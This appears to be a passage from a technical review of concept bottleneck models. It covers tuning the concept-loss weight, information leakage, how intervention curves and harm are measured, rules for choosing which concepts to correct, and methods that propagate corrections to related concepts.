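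Many papers write the concept loss as a single term without showing whether it is a sum or an average over concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga reports a concept weight of 10 for a dataset of scenes with 102 concepts. That would multiply the average loss per concept by 10 if the term is an average, but by 1,020 if it is a sum, so anyone reusing the value needs to check the code.

Even after converting between sums and averages, λ is not comparable across tasks, because the task losses differ in size. A model that has learned nothing about 200 equally common species has a cross-entropy of ln 200, or about 5.3. For a yes/no concept, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. With a weight of 1.12 on the average concept loss, the bird model's task loss would start out about seven times as large as its weighted concept loss. If the task were a yes/no diagnosis, the weighted concept loss would start out slightly larger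 than the task loss.

Builders may also weight concepts individually. Koh and colleagues gave every bird concept an equal share of the total concept loss, but adjusted each concept's loss for the imbalance between present and absent labels, which was about 1 to 9 on average. This encouraged the model to learn the rarer positive labels instead of mostly predicting "absent". Splitting a property into more yes/no concepts also gives it more influence on the total. If wing colour becomes ten concepts and size becomes three, wing colour has more than three times as much influence.

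The pull on a single concept depends on the weight of that concept's own loss, not on the total weight across concepts. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, leaving aside the adjustment for imbalance, this pull could never exceed 0.01, so even a small conflict with the task loss could have overcome it. The model still predicted the concepts accurately, probably because all images of a species share the same annotations, so learning the species also helped with the concepts. A λ that works there may be much too low for a dataset with separate annotations for each image.

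### When concepts are missing

Raising λ can make a model use its concepts more faithfully, but it cannot supply information that the concepts lack. The previous section described a species that has both black wings and a red beak, with only the wings in the bottleneck. Half of all black-winged birds belong to the species. If they all get the same wing value, the label predictor can do no better than give each a probability of 50%, for a task loss of 0.69. If the encoder outputs 0.95 for those with red beaks and a lower value for the rest, a sensitive enough label predictor can reduce that loss almost to zero. The extra concept loss can be very small:

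| Wing value without a red beak | Extra concept loss per black-winged bird | λ above which leaking no longer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.273 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.027 | 26 |
| 0.94 | 0.005 | 131 |

A larger λ therefore tends to shrink the leaked signal rather than remove it. To use a smaller signal, f needs larger weights, and larger weights increase t. Once the signal is small enough, f can no longer learn to use it in the time available, and task accuracy falls.

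Parisini and colleagues observed both effects when they removed concepts from their datasets. Task accuracy stayed about the same at low λ, because leakage made up for the missing concepts, but fell at high λ. Label predictors trained on true concept values reached 65.5% to 84.0% accuracy with the reduced sets, compared with almost 100% with the full sets.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* gives an example with small pictures of clothing and accessories. The eight concepts include "tops" but do not distinguish T-shirts from pullovers and shirts, so the true concept values allow at most 60% task accuracy. A joint soft model reached 91.2%, but its accuracy fell to 60% as an oracle corrected more of its concepts.

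Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the annotations leave out information the task needs, a model has to leak to be accurate, because faithful concept values cannot carry that information. If so, setting λ means choosing between accuracy before any corrections and predictable behaviour when concepts are corrected, at least in an ordinary bottleneck model. Shin and colleagues' jointly trained skin disease models may be an example, since their error started low and rose as concepts were corrected.

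A side channel passes extra unlabelled values to the label predictor, so the model can use these, rather than the concept values, to carry information the concepts leave out. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that this also improves concept accuracy, since the model no longer has to trade it against task accuracy. On birds, adding a side channel to an ordinary bottleneck model raised concept accuracy from 80.9% to 82.8%. But on the clothing data, where the concepts leave out the most and the benefit should be largest, concept accuracy fell slightly, from 96.7% to 96.1%.

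*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) tested six values of λ between 0 and 5 on a model related to the concept embedding model, using an incomplete version of the bird data and a quarter of the training images. High values lowered task accuracy when no concepts were corrected, and low values lowered concept accuracy. The paper recommends values between 1 and 2.5. Corrections improved accuracy at every value, even 0, but the model had an added loss that trained it to predict the label from fully corrected concepts, so the result does not show that an ordinary joint model would respond well to corrections at a low λ.

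### Choosing λ

The following procedure combines Parisini and colleagues' design advice with the other results in this section.

1. **Check the concepts first.** Train label predictors on the true concept values, starting with a linear one and then trying more flexible ones. Train an ordinary network on the same task for comparison. If a flexible label predictor does much better than the linear one, use it in the bottleneck model. If even the flexible ones fall well short of the ordinary network, important concepts are probably missing, and no λ will make up for them.

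2. **Choose the encoding before tuning λ.** For yes/no concepts, probabilities usually leak less than logits and are easier to correct. Anyone who changes the encoding later should tune λ again.

3. **Search a wide range.** Check whether the code sums or averages the concept losses, and convert any value taken from another paper. Parisini and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 10 on birds and skin lesions. Train several models at each value, because some runs may fail when λ is high.

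4. **Train sequential and independent models for comparison.** If a joint model with a large λ predicts the label much less accurately than the sequential model, its label predictor has probably not learned properly. A larger λ is unlikely to help.

5. **Test corrections on images that the model has not trained on.** Koh and colleagues retrained their final bird models on the training and validation images together, which made it difficult to use the validation images for this purpose. Reject any λ at which corrections reduce task accuracy, even if concept accuracy is high.

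6. **Choose according to how people will use the model.** Espinosa Zarlenga sets the weight of an added loss by the area under the intervention curve on validation data, and the same measure can be used for λ. It suits a model whose users will correct many concepts. If a radiologist will check only two concepts per x-ray, accuracy after two corrections is a better guide.

7. **Break ties in favour of less leakage.** If several values do about equally well, compare their CTL and ICL scores. For soft models, Parisini and colleagues recommend a fairly high λ within the range where leakage is lowest. If the sequential or independent model does as well as the best joint one, use that instead, since it has no λ to set.

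## How intervention performance is measured

Comparing how well models respond to corrections requires a standard test. Several choices in that test affect the result, and some can change which model looks best.

### The standard test

Most researchers follow a version of the procedure that Koh and colleagues introduced:

1. Run the encoder g on every test image and record the task accuracy of f with no corrections.
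2. For each image, choose a concept that the oracle has not yet corrected.
3. Replace its predicted value with the annotated one.
4. Run f again to get a new label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the oracle has supplied every concept or a set budget runs out.
6. At each number of corrections, average the task accuracy over all the test images. If the order is random, average over several orders as well. Plot the averages against the number of corrections.

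The resulting intervention curve counts every value that the oracle supplies, including those the model had already predicted correctly. Koh and colleagues' independent bird model got 3.4% of concept values wrong, or about four of the 112 per photograph. Twenty random corrections would therefore fix only 0.7 mistakes on average, which is one reason curves for random corrections rise slowly at first.

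Input noise also affects how much corrections help. In artificial data that Shin and colleagues generated, two corrections halved the task error when the noise was moderate, but halving it took 17 when the noise was high. With almost no noise, the error was near zero before any corrections.

### Groups, hidden parts and species-wide labels

The oracle can correct one yes/no concept at a time or a whole group, such as all the wing-colour concepts. On the bird data, correcting in random order halved the task error after 43 single concepts or 11 of the 28 groups. A group contains four concepts on average, so both tests corrected about the same number of concepts. Group correction therefore looks more efficient only if the plot counts groups instead of concepts. If a person can name the wing colour in one answer, counting groups better reflects the effort involved.

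Shin and colleagues found that correcting whole groups of concepts was generally less effective than choosing the same number of concepts individually. Concepts in the same group, such as several facts about a bird's wing, tend to overlap more than facts about its wing, beak and tail.

A test also needs a rule for body parts that are out of view. Koh and colleagues replaced a prediction with the true value only if the part was visible. Shin and colleagues describe another common practice, marking the concepts of a hidden part as absent. To isolate its effect, they selected bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. But the error rose as they marked more hidden parts as absent, reaching more than seven times its starting level. A black tern has black wings even when the photograph does not show them, so marking them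 as absent is wrong. Leaving the model's prediction in place avoids this problem.

The species-wide bird annotations also make the test easier. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. The majority vote labels them all black, so the oracle "corrects" a tern with white underparts to black, which helps the model identify the species. A person who looked at the photograph and answered "white" could make the prediction wrong. Shin and colleagues found that corrections reduced the error much less without the majority vote. A steep curve on this dataset is therefore partly due to corrections that describe a typical member of the species rather than the bird in the photograph.

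### Choosing which concept to correct

The usual baseline is to correct concepts in a random order. Parisini and colleagues draw a new random order for each image, while *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* averages over five random selections of concept groups. Researchers can also use the same order for every image, which they find on validation data by repeatedly adding the concept that improves accuracy most. An adaptive order uses the model's predictions for each image.

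Shin and colleagues compared random order with five other rules. The last column counts the forward and backward passes through f that each rule needs to choose among k concepts and make the final prediction.

| Rule | Concept it corrects first | Passes through f |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 1 |
| Concept uncertainty | The one with a probability closest to 0.5 | 1 |
| Concept error | The one whose prediction is furthest from the true value | 1 |
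| Contribution | The one with the largest effect on the class scores, estimated from gradients | 3 |
| Expected change | The one whose true value is likely to change the label probabilities most | 2k + 2 |
| Expected certainty | The one whose true value is likely to make the label most certain | 2k + 2 |

The concept-error rule needs the true values in advance, so it only indicates how well a better rule might do. For expected change, the score of concept j is

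sⱼ = (1 − ĉⱼ) D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉⱼ D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here ŷ is the current set of label probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the sets that f would produce with the concept at 0 or 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score weights each possible answer by how likely the encoder considers it. The expected-certainty rule instead uses the drop in entropy:

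sⱼ = H(ŷ) − [(1 − ĉⱼ) H(ŷ₀) + ĉⱼ H(ŷ₁)]

The two scores can differ. If an answer would move the model from 90% sure the bird is a crow to 90% sure it is a raven, the label probabilities change greatly but the model is no more certain than before.

On the bird data, correcting the most uncertain concepts first halved the error after 12 concepts, compared with 43 in random order. After 20 corrections, it had reduced the error by more than 16 percentage points, while random order had reduced it by less than 4. The advantage was smaller when concepts were corrected in groups, where halving the error took 7 groups instead of 11. On the skin disease data, choosing concepts by expected change worked best, but its advantage over random order was also smaller.

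No rule was reliable in every setting. The contribution rule did no better than random order on groups of bird concepts, perhaps because averaging the scores within a group hides useful differences. The expected-certainty rule did worse than random order with sequential or joint training. On artificial data, it also did worse than random order when every class had distinctive concept values, but it was the best practical rule when classes came in families of ten with similar concept values.

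The extra computation rarely matters. With 112 concepts, the expected-change rule needs 226 passes through f, but f is usually tiny and an expert's time is far more expensive. If people can answer for several images, it also helps to divide a fixed total number of corrections among them. Shin and colleagues found that making more corrections on the hard images usually reduced the error more than giving every image the same number.

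Chauhan and colleagues designed a rule called CooP that also accounts for the cost of each question:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

The uncertainty is the entropy of the concept prediction. The influence is the expected change in the probability of the label the model currently predicts. Researchers tune the three weights on validation data. For chest x-rays, Chauhan and colleagues gave the easiest concepts a relative cost of 1, harder ones 3 and the hardest 10.

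CooP's formula for influence averages the label probability over the possible answers before comparing it with the current probability, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the encoder gives a concept a probability of 0.5, and the label's probability is 0.5 now but would be 0.9 with the concept present and 0.1 with it absent. The average is still 0.5, so the influence is zero even though either answer would change the label's probability by 0.4. Shin and colleagues' expected-change score avoids this because it averages divergences, which are never negative. CooP can still choose the concept because it also scores uncertainty, which is highest at a probability of 0.5.

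A good fixed order beat random order on bird photographs, knee x-rays and chest x-rays, and CooP beat both. On birds, uncertainty or influence alone also beat the fixed order, but combining them worked best. The size of CooP's gain is unclear. The paper's abstract gives it as 5–10% over competitive baselines after five questions, while the results section gives 20–25% over any fixed order. Chauhan and colleagues also tested an order that uses the test labels to find the most helpful concept at each step. It did noticeably better than CooP, so better rules for choosing concepts may be possible.

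Their examples also show a problem with testing adaptive rules on birds. For one photograph, the fixed order started with features that were easy to see, such as the bill shape. CooP asked for the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. An oracle with species-wide labels can answer these questions, but a person looking at the same photograph might not be able to, so the savings from CooP could be considerably smaller in practice.

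### Reducing a curve to one number

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* defines two summaries of the curve. If A(i) is the task accuracy after i of n corrections, the area under the curve is

area = (1/n) [A(1) + A(2) + … + A(n)]

The other summary averages the improvement at each step. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

average gain = (1/n) [A(n) − A(0)]

Parisini and colleagues use only the endpoint, where the oracle has corrected every concept, and compare it with a reference. They train a new label predictor of the same design on the true concept values and define the intervention score as

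S_int = reference accuracy − A(k)

A score of zero means that the model's own f, when given true concept values, does as well as a predictor trained on them. An independently trained model scores zero by construction, because its f was trained on true concept values. The order of corrections does not affect S_int, because every order ends with the same true concept values.

These summaries can give conflicting results. In an invented example, two models have the same five concepts, and a label predictor trained on the true concept values gets 95% of labels right.

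| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no corrections | 70% | 80% |
| After 1 correction | 78% | 76% |
| After 2 | 84% | 74% |
| After 3 | 88% | 78% |
| After 4 | 90% | 86% |
| After 5 | 91% | 95% |
| Area under the curve | 86.2% | 81.8% |
| Average gain per correction | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| S_int | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Model B has a perfect S_int and is more accurate without corrections, but a radiologist who corrected one, two or three concepts would make its predictions worse. Model A is better for that radiologist, as its area under the curve suggests. Model A also has the higher average gain, but this is partly because it starts from a lower accuracy, which can inflate the measure.

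The area depends on the annotations as well as the model. When *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* replaced 64 of the bird concepts with random ones, the area for an ordinary joint model fell from 54.4% to 32.1%. The paper suggests using the area to compare two sets of annotations for the same images.

When concepts are missing from the bottleneck, S_int can also be zero even though corrections lower accuracy. In the earlier example with only black wings in the bottleneck, correcting the wings lowered accuracy from 100% to 75%. A label predictor trained on the true wing values would also get 75%, so S_int is zero despite the leakage and the drop. S_int measures how far f falls short of the best use of the true concepts, not whether corrections improved the model. Reporting accuracy before and after correction alongside S_int avoids this confusion.

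### Harm from subsets and orders of corrections

Averaging over random orders can hide particular corrections that do damage. Verghese and colleagues therefore define harm for each subset S of the concepts:

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

R(S) is the average task loss after an oracle corrects exactly the concepts in S, and R(∅) is the loss with no corrections. Any side-channel values stay fixed. Correcting S is harmful when η(S) is above zero. This harm can appear before accuracy changes, because the loss also rises when the model becomes less confident in a correct label.

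Three summaries follow from this definition:

- **Endpoint harm** is η when S contains every concept.
- **Maximum partial harm** is the largest η for any subset that contains some of the concepts but not all of them.
- **Harmful-path prevalence** is the share of correction orders that pass through at least one harmful partial subset.

Five concepts give 2⁵ = 32 subsets to correct and 5! = 120 orders in which to correct them. Verghese and colleagues checked every subset and every order in their artificial data. The orders add little computation because they all pass through the same 32 subsets. Each test example needs only one run of f per subset, and the stored average losses can then be looked up for the six subsets in each order.

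Suppose the loss is 1.00 before any corrections. When the oracle corrects only two concepts, one of the ten possible pairs raises the loss to 1.20 and each of the other nine lowers it to 0.78, so the average after two corrections is 0.82. If the averages after one, three, four and five corrections are 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, the average loss falls at every step even though correcting that one pair raises the loss.

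But the maximum partial harm is 0.20. The harmful pair can be corrected in two orders and the rest in six, so 12 of the 120 orders pass through the harmful pair, a prevalence of 10%. The endpoint harm is −0.60, so looking only at full correction would miss the problem too.

The number of subsets doubles with each added concept. The ten knee concepts have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable when f is small, but 50 bird concepts have about 10¹⁵. For the birds, Verghese and colleagues sampled 512 orders and used them for every model they compared. Those orders include at most about 25,000 partial subsets, so the true maximum harm could be higher than the maximum they observed.

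For prevalence in the bird experiment, an order counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point before the end, so a negligible rise counted the same as a serious one. Maximum partial harm shows whether the rises are large enough to matter. Comparing prevalence between orders of five and 50 corrections could also be misleading, because the longer orders have 49 chances to cross the threshold and the shorter ones have only four.

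An order can be free of harm by this definition and still include a bad correction. If the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and then rises to 0.9, the second correction made the prediction worse, but the loss never exceeded its starting level. Verghese and colleagues use a stricter condition, monotonicity, which requires that correcting one more concept never raises the average loss, whichever concepts the oracle has already corrected. A correction can still hurt some images under this condition, as long as it helps others by at least as much in total.

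### Intervenability for ordinary networks

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), give a more general definition that also covers networks without a bottleneck. They define intervenability as the expected drop in task loss after an edit:

intervenability = E[L_Y(ŷ, y) − L_Y(ŷ′, y)]

Here ŷ is the original prediction and ŷ′ is the prediction after the edit. The average is over test examples and a chosen distribution of edits. These edits can target random subsets of concepts, follow an adaptive rule or insert incorrect values. If the edit always sets the concepts in one subset S to their true values, intervenability is −η(S). If the distribution covers many subsets, benefits from some can offset harm from others, as in an average curve.

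An ordinary network has no concept values to overwrite, so Laguna and colleagues edit its internal activations:

1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z of one layer. This needs only a small validation set with concept labels.
2. Find new activations z′ that are close to z but from which the probe predicts the desired concept values c′. The method does this by minimising w L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′), where d is a distance and w sets how strongly the edit must satisfy the probe.
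3. Run the rest of the network on z′ to get the new label.

This is one answer to the earlier problem that a probe does not show how to change a concept inside a network. However, the smallest edit that produces the desired probe output may also alter other features. With a linear probe and Euclidean distance, the edit moves the activations along combinations of the probe's weight vectors, and those directions can also carry other information. A change in the label therefore does not prove that the original prediction depended on the concept. A poor result may also be due to the probe rather than the network.

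Since this measure is differentiable, Laguna and colleagues also used it for training. They left the layers up to z unchanged and trained the later ones to predict the right label after edits. On chest x-rays, the resulting networks responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models. But the comparison included only jointly trained bottleneck models, and independently trained ones often respond better to corrections.

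### What a curve reveals about leakage

The shortfalls in the previous section's table of paired models are S_int scores in percentage points. The soft and logit models trained with a λ of 5, for example, had S_int scores of 0.000 and 0.301 despite nearly equal accuracy. More detailed measures of concept accuracy, such as AUC, were also nearly identical within each pair. Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores, CTL and ICL, correctly identified the worse model in all three pairs, while the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) varied too much between repeated measurements to distinguish the models in each pair.

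Parisini and colleagues then trained soft and logit models with many values of λ on eight datasets. The table shows how strongly each leakage score correlated with S_int, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial numbers, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Artificial numbers, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
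| 2D shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 2D shapes, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL did better than OIS on every dataset, and its correlation was statistically significant on all eight. OIS had a slightly higher correlation than ICL on three of the datasets, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores systematically outperform OIS. All three scores correlated less strongly with S_int when the true concepts were more strongly related.

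Even the CTL correlations leave much of the variation in S_int unexplained. A correlation of 0.84 accounts for about 71% of it, but 0.49 accounts for only 24%. The models also covered a wide range of λ, which affects both leakage and the response to corrections, so the correlations are better evidence that CTL can detect a badly chosen λ than that it can rank similar models. Corrections still need to be tested directly when CTL is low, particularly on the skin lesions.

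For models with a single number per concept, Parisini and colleagues argue that poor performance under correction always indicates leakage, but good performance does not rule it out. For example, if a label predictor recognises a species only when the wing value is above 0.4, a value of 0.7 or 0.9 can carry extra information about the beak without changing the prediction. Correcting the value to 1 doesn't change the prediction either. Accuracy can therefore rise as concepts are corrected, even though the wing value leaks information about the beak.

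A flawed test can also make accuracy fall. In Shin and colleagues' study, error rose sevenfold after perfect concept predictions only because the test marked hidden parts as absent. Badly chosen replacement values for logits can lower accuracy too. A falling curve is strong evidence of leakage only after such causes have been ruled out. A fall partway along the curve may also come from mixing true and predicted values.

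The test cannot measure leakage in concept embedding models. Correcting "black wings" only selects one of the two vectors that the encoder computed from the image, and both can contain information about the species, so the correction does not remove the leaked information. S_int can therefore be zero in a model that leaks heavily. These models can keep almost the same task accuracy on birds when 90% of the concepts are removed, so much of what f uses does not depend on the named concepts.

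Leakage can make corrections look more effective. Training with simulated corrections often gives f the vector that matches the true concept value, which rewards the encoder for putting more information about the label into that vector than into the other. Correcting a bird's wing colour then gives f extra information about the species as well as the correct colour. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and found it on the bird data and one artificial dataset, but not on the 2D shapes, 3D shapes or skin lesions. It was stronger in models with a high λ and frequent simulated corrections. In these models, a steep rise in accuracy does not show that the label predictor is using the corrected concept.

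## Correcting one concept while related concepts stay wrong

Correcting a concept to its true value can make a prediction worse, even when the concept set is complete. Concepts such as "webbed feet" and "swims" usually occur together, so the label predictor f may never have been trained on an example with only one of them. Correcting one and leaving the other wrong can give f such an example.

### A duck with one of two concepts corrected

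Suppose a model tells ducks from pigeons using only two concepts, "has webbed feet" and "swims". In the training data, every duck has webbed feet and swims, and no pigeon does either, so the concepts determine the label. Given a photograph of a duck in long grass, the encoder g predicts 0 for both concepts. A person spots a webbed foot and changes "has webbed feet" to 1, but leaves "swims" at 0.

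The training data do not determine what f outputs next. Let w and s be the values for "webbed feet" and "swims", and let f predict "duck" when its score is above zero. The four label predictors below all give the same score for any given training bird.

| Score | Pigeon (w = 0, s = 0) | Duck (w = 1, s = 1) | Only "webbed feet" corrected (w = 1, s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4w − 2 | −2 | 2 | 2, duck |
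| 2w + 2s − 2 | −2 | 2 | 0, undecided |
| 4s − 2 | −2 | 2 | −2, pigeon |
| 6s − 2w − 2 | −2 | 2 | −4, pigeon |

In the last row, the correction makes the model more confident that the duck is a pigeon. If another concept, such as a flat bill, had put "duck" narrowly ahead, the same correction could make a right answer wrong. Penalising large weights would favour the second row, but when many concepts overlap, some can still get weights that make sense only in combination with the others.

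Independent training does not prevent this, because all four label predictors fit the true concept values perfectly. Correcting "swims" as well gives the right answer in every row. Several methods therefore use each correction to update related concepts automatically, which also leaves the person with fewer corrections to make.

### Predicting the concepts in sequence

Havasi and colleagues built an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order. Each concept has its own small network, which receives the image features and the values drawn for earlier concepts. The model draws 0 or 1 for the first concept, uses that value to predict the second, and so on through the list. It draws 200 complete sets of concept values this way, passes each to f and averages the predictions.

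Suppose the model predicts "webbed feet" first and gives it a probability of 0.1 for the duck in the grass. The probability of "swims" is 0.95 if the model has sampled "webbed feet" as present and 0.1 if it has not, for a weighted average of 0.185. When a person marks the feet as webbed, the probability of "swims" rises to 0.95.

Correcting "swims" is harder, because the model draws "webbed feet" first. It still draws webbed feet 10% of the time, but weights each set by the probability it would have given to the person's answer. That weight is 0.95 for sets with webbed feet and 0.1 for the others, so the weighted share with webbed feet is 0.095/0.185, or 51%. This estimate is rough because only about 20 of the 200 sets have webbed feet, and it gets rougher when the model gave the person's answer a very low probability.

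The table compares this model with an ordinary hard model on birds and hospital records. The hospital task is to predict an early-warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Concept accuracy here is the percentage of cases in which the model gets every concept right.

| Model | Bird concepts | Bird species | Hospital concepts | Hospital score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard | 68.0 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
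| Autoregressive hard | 81.4 | 81.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 |

The autoregressive model also responded best to corrections on both datasets. Its large gain on bird concepts probably comes partly from the annotations, which are the same for every photograph of a species. Once the first few concepts have narrowed down the species, the model can infer the rest, so it gets every concept right about as often as it gets the species right. Concepts that vary between photographs of one species would be harder to infer from each other.

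The method makes few assumptions about how concepts depend on each other, but it has to learn each dependence from data. It is also slow. On birds, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 83 seconds instead of 51, and the model needed 200 epochs instead of 150, so training took about 4.6 hours instead of 2.1. On the hospital data, an epoch took more than six times as long. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the method took 15 times as long as an ordinary model to make predictions on the bird data.

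### A joint distribution over the logits

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* doesn't predict concepts in sequence. For each image, the encoder outputs an average logit for every concept and a covariance matrix, which describes how the logits vary together. The model assumes the logits follow a multivariate normal distribution, draws sets of logits from it, turns them into 0s and 1s, and averages f's predictions over the draws.

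A correction updates the other logits through a standard formula for normal distributions. For two concepts, it is

new average for "swims" = μₛ + (Σₛw / Σww)(ℓw − μw)

Here μₛ and μw are the predicted average logits, Σₛw is the covariance of the two logits, Σww is the variance of the "webbed feet" logit, and ℓw is its corrected value. Suppose the averages are −2 for "webbed feet" and −1 for "swims", the variance is 4 and the covariance is 3. If a person marks the feet as webbed and the model sets that logit to 2, the new average for "swims" is −1 + (3/4)(2 + 2) = 2. The corresponding probability rises from 0.27 to 0.88. f receives a 1 for the corrected concept.

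The covariance matrix can differ for each image or be the same for all of them. The per-image version responded better to corrections on photographs, while the shared version was slightly better on artificial data with fixed correlations.

Before any corrections, the per-image model classified 69.9% of birds correctly, compared with 69.2% for the autoregressive model and 67.7% for an ordinary hard model. When an oracle corrected the most uncertain concepts first, the stochastic models gained the most from the first few corrections. The autoregressive model caught up with or overtook them only when nearly every concept was corrected. The researchers attribute this to independent training, because the autoregressive model's f was trained on true concept values, while the stochastic models' f was trained jointly on predicted ones. The comparison therefore reflects differences in training as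 well as in model design.

The method also worked with concepts labelled by a vision-language model. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 892 such concepts, it far outperformed the alternatives, while the autoregressive model's accuracy dipped during the corrections. But on the smaller CIFAR-10, the first few corrections in random order raised concept accuracy without a matching gain in task accuracy, probably because the labels were noisy.

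Predictions take about as long as in an ordinary model. Memory use grows with the square of the number of concepts. The matrix needs 6,328 separate numbers for 112 concepts and 398,278 for 892. The main assumption is that logits are related linearly and in pairs, so within one image, a given change to "webbed feet" always shifts "swims" by the same amount, whatever the other concepts are. The model can't exactly represent a rule such as "exactly one of these three wing colours is present".

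### A network that updates the other concepts

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small network to a finished model. They train it by simulating corrections:

1. Start with the encoder's predictions and replace the most uncertain concept with its true value.
2. Pass all the concept values, corrected and uncorrected, to the new network, which predicts every concept again.
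3. Restore the corrected values, so that the network cannot overrule the person.
4. Use the updated values to choose the next concept to correct, and repeat until every concept is corrected.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the average error of its concept predictions over all the steps.

At test time, f receives the updated values. The encoder and f do not change, so this works with many kinds of concept model.

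The updates greatly improved the concept predictions. With them, a sequential bird model needed 11 corrections instead of 23 to cut the concept loss to a tenth of its starting value. Each of these corrections covers a whole group of concepts. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs with 85 concepts, the same reduction took about 16 corrections instead of more than 60. Label accuracy improved less. The bird model needed about 16 corrections instead of 24 to reach 93.9%, its accuracy with every concept corrected.

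Singhi and colleagues report areas under the intervention curve. Dividing these by the 28 possible corrections gives the approximate average accuracy on birds:

| Model | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Concept embedding | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Joint | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| Independent | 94.8% | 95.7% |

The independent model did better without the updates than any other model did with them. It had the same encoder as the sequential model, so the gap of about seven points between those two comes entirely from how f was trained. On this dataset, training f on true concept values helped far more than spreading corrections to related concepts. The updates helped in both cases, so builders can combine them with training on true values.

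The network has only one to three hidden layers, so it should add little to prediction time. It can learn non-linear relationships between concepts, but what it learns depends on the corrections simulated in training. When tested with random corrections, a version trained by correcting the most uncertain concepts did worse than one trained with random corrections. The method therefore relies on people choosing which concepts to correct in much the same way as the simulation did.

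The gains were also small on a dataset of celebrity faces with eight noisy concepts, where the sequential model's accuracy stayed below 38% even after all eight were corrected. Correcting concepts helps little when even their true values predict the label poorly.

### Which relationships a correction should follow

Two concepts can be correlated in the training data for reasons that do not hold for new images. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* criticises the stochastic method because it spreads corrections along such spurious correlations. The paper's alternative arranges concepts in a causal graph and spreads corrections only from causes to effects. Correcting "pneumonia" would then raise the predicted probability of "fever", but correcting "fever" would not change the prediction for "pneumonia".

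That restriction suits questions about what would happen if a doctor changed something in the patient. It suits ordinary corrections less well, because learning that a patient has a fever is evidence for pneumonia. The causal model needed fewer corrections than the other models to improve its predictions, but the test corrected concepts from the top of the true causal graph down, which favours a model that spreads corrections in that direction.

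Some relationships between concepts hold by definition. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), marking a sub-concept as present also marks its parent as present, so confirming a specific kind of beak marking would also confirm that the beak has markings. Such rules are safe, but they cover few of the useful relationships.

Methods also differ in how much computation a correction needs. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) links concepts in a learned graph and passes each change to neighbouring concepts in a single forward pass. Energy-based models need repeated gradient steps to find new concept values that fit the correction.

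### Simulated corrections during training

Another approach leaves the related concepts wrong but trains f to classify correctly despite the errors. In the duck example, training f on photographs with only one of the two values corrected would help it learn that "webbed feet, does not swim" can describe a duck. RandInt, a training procedure for concept embedding models, produces such mixtures of corrected and uncorrected values by replacing each predicted probability with the true one 25% of the time.

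However, random replacement produces a narrow range of mixtures. When each of the 112 concepts is replaced independently, the number of corrections averages 28 and is almost always between 14 and 42. The label predictor therefore almost never trains on an image with only one or two corrections, which is the number a busy expert is likely to make. The encoder also tends to make fewer mistakes on its training images than on new ones, so fewer of the mixtures contain the errors that the label predictor needs to learn to handle.

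Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, identify two other weaknesses. RandInt treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected, and it penalises a wrong label equally however many corrections the model has received. Their intervention-aware concept embedding model, IntCEM, has an extra network, called a policy, that learns which concept to correct next. Each training step works as follows:

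1. Correct each concept with a probability of 25%, as in RandInt.
2. Choose a number T of further corrections. The upper limit on T varies between 2 and 6 during training.
3. Have the policy choose a concept, write in its true value, and repeat until T concepts have been corrected.
4. Compare the label predictions before and after these T corrections with the true label.

The loss has three parts:

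L = L_pred + λ_roll L_roll + λ_concept L_concept

L_pred = (L_before + γᵀ L_after) / (1 + γᵀ)

L_before and L_after are the task losses at the start and end of step 3. γ is usually 1.1, so the loss after correction gets 52% of the weight when T is 1 and 64% when T is 6. L_concept is the usual concept loss. L_roll trains the policy to imitate an oracle that tries correcting each remaining concept and picks the one that most raises the probability of the true label. The oracle needs the true label, so it can be used only in training. The task loss also trains the policy, through a smooth approximation of the policy's choices.

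Without corrections, IntCEM was about 78% accurate on birds, slightly below the concept embedding model's 79.0%, and 38.1% accurate on celebrity faces, above that model's 31.0%. With random corrections, IntCEM was clearly the most accurate model on all five datasets tested. On the birds and faces, random corrections eventually helped IntCEM more than the best greedy choice of corrections helped the concept embedding model, even though the greedy choice used the true labels.

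Training IntCEM with its learned policy helps even when people ignore the policy's suggestions about what to correct. A version trained on random sequences of corrections responded less well to corrections at test time, even when those were also chosen at random. This is probably because the learned policy concentrates training on concepts whose predicted values cause the label predictor f to make mistakes.

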